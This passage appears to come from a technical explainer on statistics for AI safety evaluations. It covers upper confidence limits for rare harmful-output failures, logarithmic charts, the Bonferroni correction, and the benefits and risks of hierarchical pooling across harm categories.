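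For a rare failure, the developer should decide before seeing the results to report a one-sided upper limit next to the counts. The entry for weapon instructions would then read "0 of 100; 95% upper limit 3.0%". This takes up hardly more space than a percentage with a margin, and it makes clear that zero observed failures doesn't prove safety.

Charts of rare failures need a logarithmic scale for the failure rate, on which each tenfold change covers the same distance. On a chart of harmless responses from 0% to 100%, the improvement from 98.76% to 99.78% is almost invisible. On a logarithmic chart of failure rates, it is three quarters as long as the distance between 1% and 0.1%. A rate of zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale, so the developer should mark a result with no failures at its upper limit, with an arrow pointing down. Logarithmic charts also have the drawback of giving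 the same space to a fall from 10% to 1% as to a fall from one in a million to one in 10 million, although the first prevents far more failures. A developer who wants to show the total number of failures should use percentage points or expected counts instead.

### Many categories at once

When a report has many categories, at least one of its upper limits is likely to be too low by chance. If a report gives 20 independent 95% limits, each with exactly a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, the developer can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of limits and so requires 99.75% limits. For a category with no failures in n trials, this raises the limit from about 3/n to 6/n, so 100 trials support a limit of 5.8% instead of 3.0%.

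Whether to make this correction depends on the claim. It is necessary if the developer claims that every category is below its limit. The ordinary limit is enough if a team responsible for weapon risks only needs to know about weapon instructions and chose that category in advance. If a report states the claim and gives the counts, readers can make the correction themselves.

High results also occur by chance. Suppose each of 20 categories has a true failure rate of 0.5% and is tested 100 times. There is about a 25% chance that at least one produces three or more failures. That category's measured failure rate would be at least six times its true rate. If the developer retrained the model and tested it again, the measured rate would probably fall even if the training had done nothing.

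### Pooling across categories

A hierarchical model deals with both problems by analysing the categories together. It treats their failure rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the data. Each category's estimate then falls between its own observed rate and the average, and is closer to its own rate when the category has more trials. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES (2025) is a framework for fitting such models to AI evaluations.

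Suppose the average failure rate across categories is 0.5%. If the true rates typically differ from it by about 0.5 points, a common version of the model gives the average as much weight as 200 trials. If they typically differ by about 0.2 points, it gives the average as much weight as 1,000 trials. For a category with 100 trials of its own, the estimates and one-sided 95% upper limits are:

| Failures in the category | Own data only | Average weighted as 200 trials | Average weighted as 1,000 trials |
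|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0%, limit 3.0% | 0.33%, limit 1.0% | 0.45%, limit 0.8% |
| 5 | 5.0%, limit 10% | 2.0%, limit 3.5% | 0.9%, limit 1.4% |

In the first row, pooling reduces the upper limit to a third or less without any extra trials in the category. The 1.0% in the middle column is the limit the evaluator would get from 299 clean trials. The evaluator ran 100, and the assumption that this category resembles the rest takes the place of the other 199.

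The second row shows what happens if it doesn't. A category with five failures in 100 trials probably has a serious problem, but pooling pulls its estimate towards the average. With the stronger pooling, its estimated rate falls from ten times the average to less than twice. If the true rate is 5%, both pooled limits are too low.

Pooling results across categories works well when nobody has reason to expect one category to differ from the others. The most dangerous categories seldom meet this condition, because developers train models hardest to refuse such requests and attackers try hardest to get around that training. The failure rate on weapon instructions could be far below or far above the average, and thousands of trials on offensive language do little to help determine which it is.

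Evaluators can pool results more cautiously. If the common distribution has heavy tails, the estimate for an unusual category stays closer to that category's own results. Evaluators can also pool only among categories of similar severity, or model how the failure rate depends on features such as the language of the prompt. But heavy tails help only when a category's results look unusual. A category with a true failure rate of 2% will show no failures in 13% of 100-trial tests. Its results then look ordinary, and the model lowers its upper limit along with all the others.

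The NIST report by Keller and colleagues distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. The 3% limit for weapon instructions is a claim about the wider population. If the evaluator cares only about those 100 prompts, and the model always answers a prompt the same way, the failure rate on them is exactly zero, with no sampling error. A narrow interval for the fixed prompts and a wide one for the population can both be correct, so a safety report has to state which quantity each interval describes.

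For high-stakes categories, it is safest to report the limit from the category's own trials next to the pooled limit. In the example with the weaker pooling, these limits are 3.0% and 1.0%, respectively.
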